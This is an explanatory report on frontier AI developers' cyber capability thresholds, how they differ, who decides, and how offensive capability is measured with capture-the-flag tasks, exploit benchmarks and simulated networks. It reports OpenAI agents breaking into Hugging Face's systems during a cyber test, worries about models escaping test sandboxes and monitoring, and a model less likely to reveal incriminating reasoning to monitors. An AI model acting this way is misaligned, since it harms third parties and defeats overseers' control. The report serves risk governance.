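# Cyber capability thresholds for frontier AI: precaution, evidence and independent checks

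## What is a cyber capability threshold, and what does crossing it trigger?

A cyber capability threshold is a written description of how good an AI model may become at attacking computer systems before its developer has to strengthen its safeguards. Developers set these thresholds for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. They publish them in safety frameworks, which are company policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards each level requires. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry body has published such a framework and named advanced cyber threats in it as a key risk. The members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that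 tests AI models, lists other shared features, including a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first published its framework in December 2023, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It is a good running example because OpenAI has spelled out most of the steps and applied both of its cyber levels to actual models in 2026.

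### From threat model to safeguards

The process begins with a threat model, an account of who might do what damage with the help of AI, and by what route. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically start from the worst plausible outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. They then set out the steps an attacker would have to complete and look for the ones that hold attackers up today. A model's help would matter most at those steps, since speeding up only the easy ones changes little. OpenAI narrows the scope further to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A break-in that ruins a single firm would fall far below that bar, and OpenAI leaves harms of that size to its other safety work.

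OpenAI derives the capability threshold from the threat model. The threshold describes what a model could do, or help someone do, that would make the severe harm meaningfully more likely. Every covered model goes through a set of automated tests before release. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is a score at which it suspects the model may have the capability. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order "deep dives", which include probing by human experts and assessments by outside evaluators.

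A test result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Part of that effort goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and chances to retry. A model that fails with a poor harness may succeed with a better one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no standard approach, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI commits to testing with its strongest settings, the best harness available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, because attackers may later find better ways to use the model.

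OpenAI's staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, and the company then decides whether the model has reached the threshold. The decision rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and not on a test score alone. If the model has reached the threshold, a Safeguards Report must set out the ways severe harm could occur in the planned release, which safeguards block each one, how well they work and how much risk remains.

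### Why developers chose capability as the trigger

A developer could use another kind of threshold instead. A compute threshold takes effect when the computation used to train a model passes a set amount. The Frontier Model Forum considers this the most straightforward kind to measure but a loose guide to danger, since more computation does not always bring more risk. A risk threshold states how likely or how severe a harm the developer will not accept. Risk is what people actually care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for a future cyberattack. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model helps to bring about a specific scenario, such as the takeover of a well-protected company network. This ties the model to a real harm, but the scenarios are hard to make both realistic and complete.

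Most developers use capability thresholds for cyber. Capabilities track risk better than compute does and are easier to measure than risk itself. The Forum also sees merit in a combined approach, using compute as an initial signal of which models to examine, then comparing those models with a reference model to see whether they are materially more capable.

Under the compromise, a developer must still defend two inferences, one from a test score to a capability and one from that capability to harm in the world. The Forum, which represents the developers, lists both among its open questions: how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold, and how test performance translates into risk.

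### High and Critical

OpenAI's definitions use a few terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it. Zero-days are valuable to attackers because no repair exists yet, and nearly every company in the Frontier Model Forum treats a model's ability to discover them as a major sign of danger. A hardened target is a system protected to a high standard.

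OpenAI uses these terms to describe two levels.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations, including by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the search for, and use of, flaws that matter in real operations | Either finds zero-days and builds working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems without human intervention; or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal |
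| The danger | A greater volume of attacks of kinds that already exist | A new kind of threat with no ready precedent |
| Duties during development | Security controls at the High standard; safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls at a Critical standard |
| Duties before release | Safeguards against misuse at the High standard | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, on top of those already in force during development |

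Safeguards against misuse can include training the model to refuse harmful requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around refusals. OpenAI can also monitor use and cut off offenders, or restrict the model to customers it trusts. Security controls protect the model and OpenAI's own systems from theft and intrusion.

The duty concerning misaligned behaviour covers harmful actions that a model takes without authorisation and without a malicious user's involvement. In cyber, OpenAI worries that a model skilled enough at intrusion, and able to act on its own for long periods, might get past the isolated test environments and monitoring the company relies on to track every other risk. The worry is no longer hypothetical, because in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents, while taking a cyber test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

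In practice, the levels differ mainly in when the duties begin. A company can build a High model, keep it in-house and finish the misuse safeguards later, but a Critical model creates obligations before anyone has decided to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development, and that it had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation used to run the monitored models.

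The Critical standard is less clear, because the 2025 framework describes safeguards for High models at length but has no equivalent for Critical ones. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of reaching it, the company was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

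The definitions leave much to judgement. "Reasonably", "many" and "novel" have no fixed measure, and "hardened" has no agreed meaning, since the Frontier Model Forum reports limited consensus on best practice in protecting a system. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objects to the stress on automation, since a model might make human attackers far more productive well before it could replace them. That objection seems right about the emphasis, but not quite about the wording. The word "including" in the High definition makes automation one example of how a model can remove bottlenecks, so OpenAI could also count a model that only makes skilled people much more productive, though it isn't obliged to.

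A company can also relax the duties that follow from a threshold. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, because it argues that its restraint would then reduce the danger less. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

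### Who decides

Most of these judgements go first to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group reviews both reports and can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards, but it cannot block anything. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and, according to OpenAI, may also act without the group's participation. The leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board itself can reverse decisions.

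OpenAI has since added checkpoints. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The post is less definite about who conducts these reviews, and says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations.

Outsiders learn the result mainly from the system card, the report on capabilities, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, but reserves the right to summarise or redact. System cards can contain unwelcome findings. In its summary of Astra's card, *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor but also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written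 reasoning. One layer of monitoring depends on that reasoning.

OpenAI wrote a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its top two cyber tiers closely follow High and Critical, but it covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. In it, OpenAI also confirms that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out the capability, even without direct evidence that they had crossed the threshold.

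### The same skill serves attack and defence

That practice has a significant drawback, because restricting a model hinders defenders as well as attackers. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and the surest way to show that it is serious is often to write an exploit. Attackers take the same two steps, so harmful work is much harder to separate from useful work in cyber than in most other fields of dangerous capability, where the two are at least partly separable. Research towards a cure, for example, does not usually involve building a weapon, so a developer can refuse to help with the weapon without greatly hindering medicine.

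GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI built for security work and rated Critical, shows how completely defensive and offensive uses can overlap. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. By OpenAI's count, the model also helped to produce working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The same findings that would help Linux's maintainers fix the kernel would help a criminal group attack computers that run it. OpenAI released the model only to a small group of vetted customers.

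Vetting and filtering can't perfectly distinguish defenders from attackers. A request to test a network for weaknesses reads much the same whoever sends it, so a filter has to look for clues about the user and the target. The Frontier Model Forum says malicious intent in cyber is very difficult to detect, and points out that attackers can break a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, or spread it over several accounts. Vetting customers in advance avoids some of these problems, but credentials can be forged, and smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software could therefore lose access that a large bank keeps.

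OpenAI acknowledges that its extra checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, and it expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) places this admission alongside a growing number of AI-fuelled attacks, which agencies and businesses would have to counter without the model's full help. Applying a threshold too early therefore leaves flaws open that defenders could have fixed, while applying it too late gives attackers the means to exploit them.

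People disagree about which of those two errors is worse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes as long as the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because small abuses would probably be noticed before large ones and the developer could then withdraw the model. This is a fair argument for tolerating some risk from customers. But it does not cover models whose weights (the numbers that make them run) have been published, since nobody can recall those, or models that break out of a test before they have any customers.

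## Where do developers draw the line, and do their definitions agree?

OpenAI sets its cyber capability thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum compared the thresholds of six member companies and described an emerging consensus. The companies worry about similar things, but their definitions differ on whose attacks count, what the model must be able to break into and how much help is too much. As a result, a model can cross one company's threshold without crossing another's.

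The table below gives the definitions the Forum recorded. "Uplift" means the ability a model gives people beyond what they could do without it. Anthropic has since removed its definition from its policy, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. The other entries are as of February.

| Developer and level | What the model can do | Whose attacks it helps | What it must defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
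| Amazon | Gives "material uplift", beyond public research and tools, in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | A "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's grasp of cyber offence | Not specified |
| Anthropic (until February 2026) | Significantly enhances or automates "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits | Not specified | Not specified |
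| Google DeepMind | Gives enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Takes over a company-sized network automatically, from start to finish | Not specified | A network that follows best practice, for example with all patches installed and multi-factor login |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automatically finds critical zero-days and reliably exploits them before defenders can find and patch them | Not specified | Popular software that follows best practice in security |
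| Meta, Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | Not specified | Individuals or companies |
| Microsoft, High | Gives "meaningful uplift" in highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits | A "low-to-medium skilled actor" | Critical infrastructure, among other targets |
| Microsoft, Critical | Gives meaningful uplift in identifying and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables novel and effective attack strategies | Low-skilled actors for vulnerabilities; well-resourced experts for novel strategies | Hardened targets, for novel strategies only |
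| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks or the search for useful flaws | Not specified | "Reasonably hardened targets", for whole attacks only |
| OpenAI, Critical | Builds zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Not specified | "Many hardened real world critical systems" for zero-days; hardened targets for novel attacks |

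These six are not the whole field. METR counted twelve developers with published safety policies in late 2025, including xAI and NVIDIA.

### The shared worries

The Forum finds two concerns in most of the frameworks. A model might enable people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, or it might carry out an entire attack without human direction. Each would remove a limit that protects potential victims today. Few people have the skill for a serious attack, and those who do can work on only a limited number at once, whereas an autonomous system could attack many targets around the clock.

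The six companies agree more on these worries than on how to define them. Only Amazon and Microsoft explicitly include a less skilled attacker in their definitions, and Amazon assumes this attacker already understands cyber offence at an undergraduate level. Meta and OpenAI are the only ones that explicitly describe an attack automated from start to finish.

A model could therefore pose one of these risks without the other. If it coached a beginner through every step of a destructive attack, it could reach Microsoft's High level but would not meet Meta's definition of an automated takeover. A system that ran whole attacks by itself, but only after an expert had spent days setting it up, might meet Meta's definition while being useless to a beginner.

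Developers also use the same level names to mean different things. Microsoft can rate a model Critical because it helps a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Critical level requires the model to act far more independently, so OpenAI might rate the same model only High. Meta is the only one of the six that counts fraud, which depends more on deceiving people than on breaking into computers.

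### The gap at the top of the skill range

The Forum acknowledges that the frameworks generally contain little about how highly skilled, well-resourced attackers might use a model, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that they may gain less from current tools and be more attentive to international norms.

Neither reason is very reassuring. An expert who learns little from a model's advice may still benefit greatly from using it to do routine work. If a model can do a week of that work overnight, a small team can attack many more targets. International norms might restrain some governments, but there is little reason to expect them to restrain criminal groups.

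The gap is also less uniform than the Forum's summary suggests. Microsoft's Critical level explicitly covers help to a "well-resourced and expert actor". OpenAI's High level names no attacker, so help to experts can count. However, OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the corresponding tier as substantial uplift "to small organizations". Read literally, that would exclude a model that mainly helped a large intelligence agency.

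Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how a developer could fill the gap, although its example comes from biology and chemistry. One threshold covers people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of weapons, and another covers well-resourced teams that want to make new ones. The second depends on whether such a team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. A cyber version could depend on whether a competent team could use a model in place of the rare specialists who find zero-days in well-protected systems.

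Counting uplift one attacker at a time can also miss the combined effect of many small gains. A model might help each of ten thousand novices only a little, and the resulting volume of attacks might still overwhelm defenders. The Forum leaves open how a threshold should treat this cumulative effect, as opposed to a large gain for a single attacker.

### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Anthropic replaced its old policy on 24 February 2026, eleven days after the Forum published its comparison. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July. It has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in positions where they could commit sabotage, and one for automated research. None is for cyberattack, so the policy does not require a particular level of safeguards for cyber capability or commit Anthropic to monitoring it. Anthropic must publish a report on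 its models' risks every three to six months, but cyber is not among the threats every report must cover.

Anthropic limits the policy to the most extreme harms, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which may explain the omission. It covers cyber in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. That framework uses tiers to assess capabilities, including cyber offence, and is the company's compliance document for California's frontier AI law.

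Anthropic's compliance framework now covers a cyber danger for which its voluntary policy sets no threshold. This is odd because Anthropic said, when it introduced the framework, that the voluntary policy would continue to reflect best practice, even where that went beyond the law.

According to *Overview*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic limited access to the model because of its cyber capabilities, not because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required it. For a later model, Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups, ranging from prohibited to benign, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the safeguards respond differently to each.

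These safeguards may be as strict as any that a threshold would have required. But with a threshold, outsiders also know in advance what should trigger a restriction, and can ask afterwards whether the company acted when it should have. Anthropic's main safety policy doesn't let them do either for cyber.

### How undefined words move a verdict

Several definitions depend on words like "significant", "meaningful" and "material". The Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement about these words, which makes it hard to compare one company's findings with another's. Suppose that 4% of novices can complete an attack by themselves and 8% can with a model's help. A developer could call that uplift significant because the success rate doubled, or insignificant because 92% of novices still fail, without contradicting its own framework.

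Amazon and OpenAI both use the word "material" in their cyber thresholds, but they apply it to different tasks. Amazon's threshold requires "material uplift" and concerns new vulnerabilities. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's lowest cyber tier already includes models that give "material technical assistance" to attackers using known methods. These definitions don't contradict each other, but the word "material" alone is little guide to where a developer draws the line.

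Uplift also depends on what attackers could do without the model, which changes over time. Anthropic's draft method for rating jailbreaks used the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A model that found the flaw before its public disclosure would have given attackers a major advantage, but finding it now adds nothing because ordinary scanners and existing models can do the same.

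If the point of comparison keeps moving, a series of models could greatly increase what attackers can do without any one model adding much to the last. In biology, developers have addressed this by fixing a date. OpenAI measures help with known biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic assesses help with new ones against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. None of the six cyber definitions has a fixed date. One drawback of adding one is that defenders also improve, so a model might get credit for attacks that no longer work on most systems. But a fixed date would at least prevent a developer from justifying a new model on the grounds that it adds little to its last release.

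"Hardened" causes a different problem, because OpenAI's definitions give no examples of what it means. Meta does give examples of what it means by best practice, such as installing all patches and requiring multi-factor login. A model might be able to get into a network with both protections, but only if no security team was watching closely enough to catch it. That model can defeat a hardened target if the protections alone make a network hardened, but not if a hardened network must also have an alert security team. OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" for High and "hardened" for Critical, so the difference between the levels could depend on how well the test network was guarded.

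OpenAI's Critical definition also requires success against "many" critical systems, but a model that produces zero-day exploits for five may have been tested on six systems or on a hundred. A developer that tests only a few systems will struggle equally to show that a model is above or below the threshold.

The phrase "of all severity levels" is even more awkward. Security specialists commonly grade vulnerabilities from low to critical, and it makes more sense to read the phrase as requiring a model to reach the top of that scale. Read literally, it would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws, which OpenAI can hardly intend. It is still unclear whether the model must find critical flaws in every system that counts towards "many", or only in some of them. A well-built system may have no critical flaws left, so failing to find one doesn't necessarily show that the model is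 weak.

Developers could replace some of these words with numbers. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve 50% of offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The tier is meant to capture autonomous attacks that cost no more than hiring human experts. An outsider could check whether a model reaches the tier by running the challenges. However, solving an eight-hour puzzle falls short of breaking into a defended company, so the number makes the test result clearer without showing how much harm would follow. METR offers the tier as an illustration, not a recommendation.

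### OpenAI's two descriptions of High

OpenAI has also described its own High level in different ways. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a December post, defines a High model as one that can either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

The post's description of intrusions is looser than the framework's. A model that advised a human team throughout a stealthy break-in would count as High under the post's description, even if the humans carried out every step. Under the framework, OpenAI would first have to argue that the advice removed a bottleneck to scaling attacks.

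The post is stricter about vulnerabilities, though. The framework covers any "operationally relevant" flaw, which could include a known one that thousands of organisations have failed to patch. A model that automatically found and exploited such flaws across the internet could be High under the framework without producing a zero-day, but the post's wording on exploits would not cover it.

The post also describes High in terms closer to Critical. Its reference to zero-day exploits against well-defended systems is much like the Critical definition, which differs in the number and severity of the flaws and in requiring that the model work without human help. The framework is the formal policy and presumably takes precedence, but a customer or journalist who relied on the post could easily misjudge what a High rating meant.

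### One model under each definition

A hypothetical model can find zero-days, some of critical severity, in popular browsers and office programs. It writes reliable exploits for them without human help, and people with modest skills can use it. But in tests against company networks with up-to-date software, multi-factor login and an alert security team, it never gets far enough to do serious damage.

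| Definition | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Over | The model helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automates their exploitation |
| Anthropic, current policy | None | The policy has no cyber threshold |
| Anthropic, earlier wording | Probably over | Chains of zero-day exploits are among the examples, although one exploit is not a chain |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Google would have to estimate how much severe harm the exploits would add |
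| Meta, Cyber 1 | Under | The model cannot take over a well-protected network |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Over, if it outpaces defenders | The model exploits critical zero-days in popular software |
| Microsoft, High | Probably over | Exploits for popular software could help less skilled people mount destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Over, on a plain reading | The model helps low-skilled people exploit major vulnerabilities, even though it fails against hardened networks |
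| OpenAI, High | Over | The model automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Disputable | Browsers and office programs may or may not count as "hardened real world critical systems" |
| OpenAI, December 2025 post | Disputable | A browser may or may not count as a "well-defended system" |

The model's failure against networks is enough to rule it out only under Meta's Cyber 1. Several of the other definitions list alternative criteria, so skill with zero-days can be enough to meet them. That seems reasonable if the likely attacker is an experienced criminal group that already knows how to move through company networks and lacks only a way in. But Amazon's definition and most of Microsoft's concern less skilled people, who might get past a browser's defences and not know what to do next.

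OpenAI could continue developing the model if its leadership decided that a browser was merely popular software, because the model would then be rated High. If leadership decided that browsers were hardened critical systems and that the model had defeated enough of them, the rating would be Critical and OpenAI would have to halt development.

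## How is offensive cyber capability measured?

Developers can't let a model attack a real bank to find out whether it can defeat hardened targets, so every measurement of cyber capability relies on a substitute. These substitutes range in complexity from puzzles with one right answer to simulated company networks and trials with human volunteers. The more complex tests cost more and can be harder to mark, but the cheaper ones leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult.

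### Capture-the-flag exercises

Capture-the-flag exercises, or CTFs, come from hacking competitions. The solver breaks into a small program or website, or cracks a code, to find a hidden string of text called the flag. Submitting the right flag proves success, so a computer can mark the result.

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes giving the model a Linux computer with common hacking tools and a harness for running commands. OpenAI now reports only the challenges it considers professional level. Each takes at least two linked steps and can't be solved by copying a textbook solution.

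CTFs still give the solver advantages that a real attacker wouldn't have. *PACEbench* (2025), a set of tests designed to be more realistic, says the usual CTF rests on an "assumption of guilt", because the solver knows from the start that the target has a flaw. Real intruders don't know this about their targets and may waste days on systems with no useful weakness. They may also have to get past defences that a CTF lacks. OpenAI adds that CTFs test isolated skills along paths the designers set in advance, not whether a model could plan a whole campaign and adapt when the other side responds.

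### Known flaws in real software

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws from a public catalogue instead of invented puzzles. All are in free web applications, such as online shops and content-management systems, and have severity ratings of at least 9 out of 10. In the "one-day" setting, the model gets a short description of the flaw, much as an attacker would after its publication. In the "zero-day" setting, it gets the application's address but no description, so it has to find the flaw itself. The model succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, which include reading protected files, logging in as the administrator and taking the site offline.

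The name "zero-day" is slightly misleading, since the flaws have been public since 2024. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later audit found faults in the benchmark's original design, and version 2.0 included fixes for them. OpenAI used version 1.0 to test GPT-5.3-Codex and ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble setting up the rest. OpenAI considers web applications a limited guide to overall cyber risk, because flaws in operating systems matter in more attacks.

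*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a far larger collection, with 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. In the main version of the test, the model gets a description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the repair. It must write an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. This reliably checks that the model has triggered the right flaw. The task is hard for human experts, who need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. But an attacker who can crash a program must still do more to take control of it. The collection also covers only memory-handling mistakes, mainly in C and C++ software.

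The best models in the original CyberGym experiments reproduced only about a fifth of the flaws. Even so, Wang and colleagues found 34 zero-days with the agents they tested, some by accident during the benchmark and the rest by running the agents on 431 other projects. A model can therefore fail most of a benchmark and still be useful to an attacker, who needs only one good flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that covers the whole process from discovering a flaw to repairing it.

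### From a flaw to a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the step that CyberGym leaves out. The model is given an input that triggers a known flaw, the source code and a running copy of the target, and must turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorized commands. The 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, the part of Chromium-based browsers that runs JavaScript, and the Linux kernel.

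The model must first capture a flag that it can't reach without such an exploit. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt and checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags within a two-hour limit, but only 120 passed this check. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 passed. The stricter figure makes sense for comparing models on the same task, but it understates the danger, since an attack through a different flaw does the victim just as much harm.

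The main results come from targets with standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120. Quoting the larger numbers without saying that the defences were off greatly overstates what the models did against properly protected software.

The team also removed the models' safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. With OpenAI's default safety filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits under the standard instructions. So the figure of 120 applies to people who can get around the filters, or to vetted customers for whom OpenAI has removed them.

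ExploitGym doesn't require the model to discover the flaw or use the access it gains, and it omits Windows and mobile phones. It also gives no credit for partial progress, whereas *ExploitBench* (2026) grades the steps towards a full exploit. Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, because not every flaw has a known working exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

### Simulated networks

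A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack across a simulated network. OpenAI gives the model an abstract objective and leaves it to make a plan, find weaknesses and combine them. Some of the newer scenarios include automatic defences, and one temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many at once. But OpenAI acknowledges that its ranges don't yet represent a hardened target whose defenders could disrupt an attack. They also have less of the clutter and distractions found in real networks, so the right path is easier to spot.

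*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds some of what is missing. Its eight networks contain 156 machines, 113 of them decoys that play no part in the intended attack. A few networks have antivirus software or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious behaviour. In the hardest version, the model gets only the address of an entry point. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, completing an average of 32% of the tasks inside the networks. When the researchers told it about specific weaknesses, its score rose to 46%.

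The models were poor at staying hidden. They repeatedly set off honeypots, which are traps meant to reveal an intruder, and left warnings in the logs. Their score depends on how many machines they compromise, so a noisy attack can score as high as a quiet one unless a simulated defender intervenes. An alert security team might have ended some of these attacks early.

Ranges also provide little evidence about scale. OpenAI's High threshold concerns removing limits on how many attacks someone can carry out, but a range tests the model on one network at a time. A model that can take over one simulated company network might do the same to hundreds of real ones in a week, or it might need so much adjustment for each that an attacker would gain little.

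### Experts and human trials

In expert-led assessments, often called red-teaming, security specialists work directly with the model. They might ask it to find a flaw or write a deceptive message, then adjust their requests when they notice something interesting. These assessments have no preset marker of success, such as a captured flag, so the specialists must judge whether the model's help would matter in a real operation. The Frontier Model Forum values this method because it can reveal abilities that standard tests miss.

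The result of an exercise with specialists depends on who they are and how much time they have, and the exercise is hard to repeat in the same way on a later model. Specialists may also supply the skill that a less able attacker lacks, for example by noticing the model's mistakes. The Forum recommends checking whether the model does significantly better than other available tools at the steps that hold attackers up, such as discovering a zero-day.

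Controlled trials measure uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or with ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare the two groups' results. This is the most direct way to measure uplift, because a test of the model alone can't show how much it would help a beginner. Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds depend on uplift.

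A search of research preprints found no controlled trial from 2025 or 2026 of how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, although a company or government may have run one and published it elsewhere or not at all. The nearest studies concern defence. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied 58 people and found that working with AI led to fewer false alarms when they looked for phishing emails and fewer missed attacks when they looked for intrusions. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment on whether AI helps people repair flaws, but no results have been reported yet.

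*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a fuller example from biology, a trial that randomly assigned novices to use either AI models or the internet for five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The Forum helped to fund the trial. A cyber version might well be easier to run, since the volunteers would need a simulated network rather than a secure laboratory. It would still leave out the months of practice and the motive that a criminal might have.

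### How many successes should count?

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. They can report the average success rate or count the task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. Researchers call the second measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises quickly as k increases.

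| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 3 | In 12 | In 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 15% |
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 81% |
| 30% | 66% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With twelve attempts, a model that fails 70% of the time is almost indistinguishable from one that fails 10% of the time.

OpenAI runs each CTF 16 times and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one attempt. If this means the best 12 of the 16 attempts, a single success among the 16 is enough, and the last column is the relevant one. In its ranges, a scenario counts as passed if any of 16 trials succeeds. For CVE-Bench, OpenAI averages over three attempts.

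Other evaluators make different choices even when they use the same tasks, such as Cybench, a public collection of about 40 CTFs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) averages three runs and allows up to three answers in each, while the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. Comparing the two percentages directly would therefore give very little evidence of which model is better.

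Whether a model appears capable of a task can depend on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, treat a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds in at least two of five attempts, to exclude lucky successes. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would meet that standard only 8% of the time, but it would achieve at least one success in 16 attempts 81% of the time.

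The formula assumes that every task is equally hard, which is rarely true. In Liu and colleagues' tests on web applications, GPT-5.5 found an average of 16% of the flaws per attempt. If every flaw had been equally hard to find, three attempts together would have found about 41% of them. They found 28%, because the model found some flaws repeatedly and others almost never. More attempts help only with tasks that the model has some chance of solving.

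One success is the right measure when an attacker can retry cheaply and in private. Someone searching for a zero-day in a copy of a browser on their own computer can fail a hundred times without the browser's maker noticing, then reuse an exploit once it works. The cost of each success is then what matters. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting it where possible. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $35 per task on average and succeeded on 120 of the 898 tasks. That is about $260 per working exploit with defences off, which many criminals could afford.

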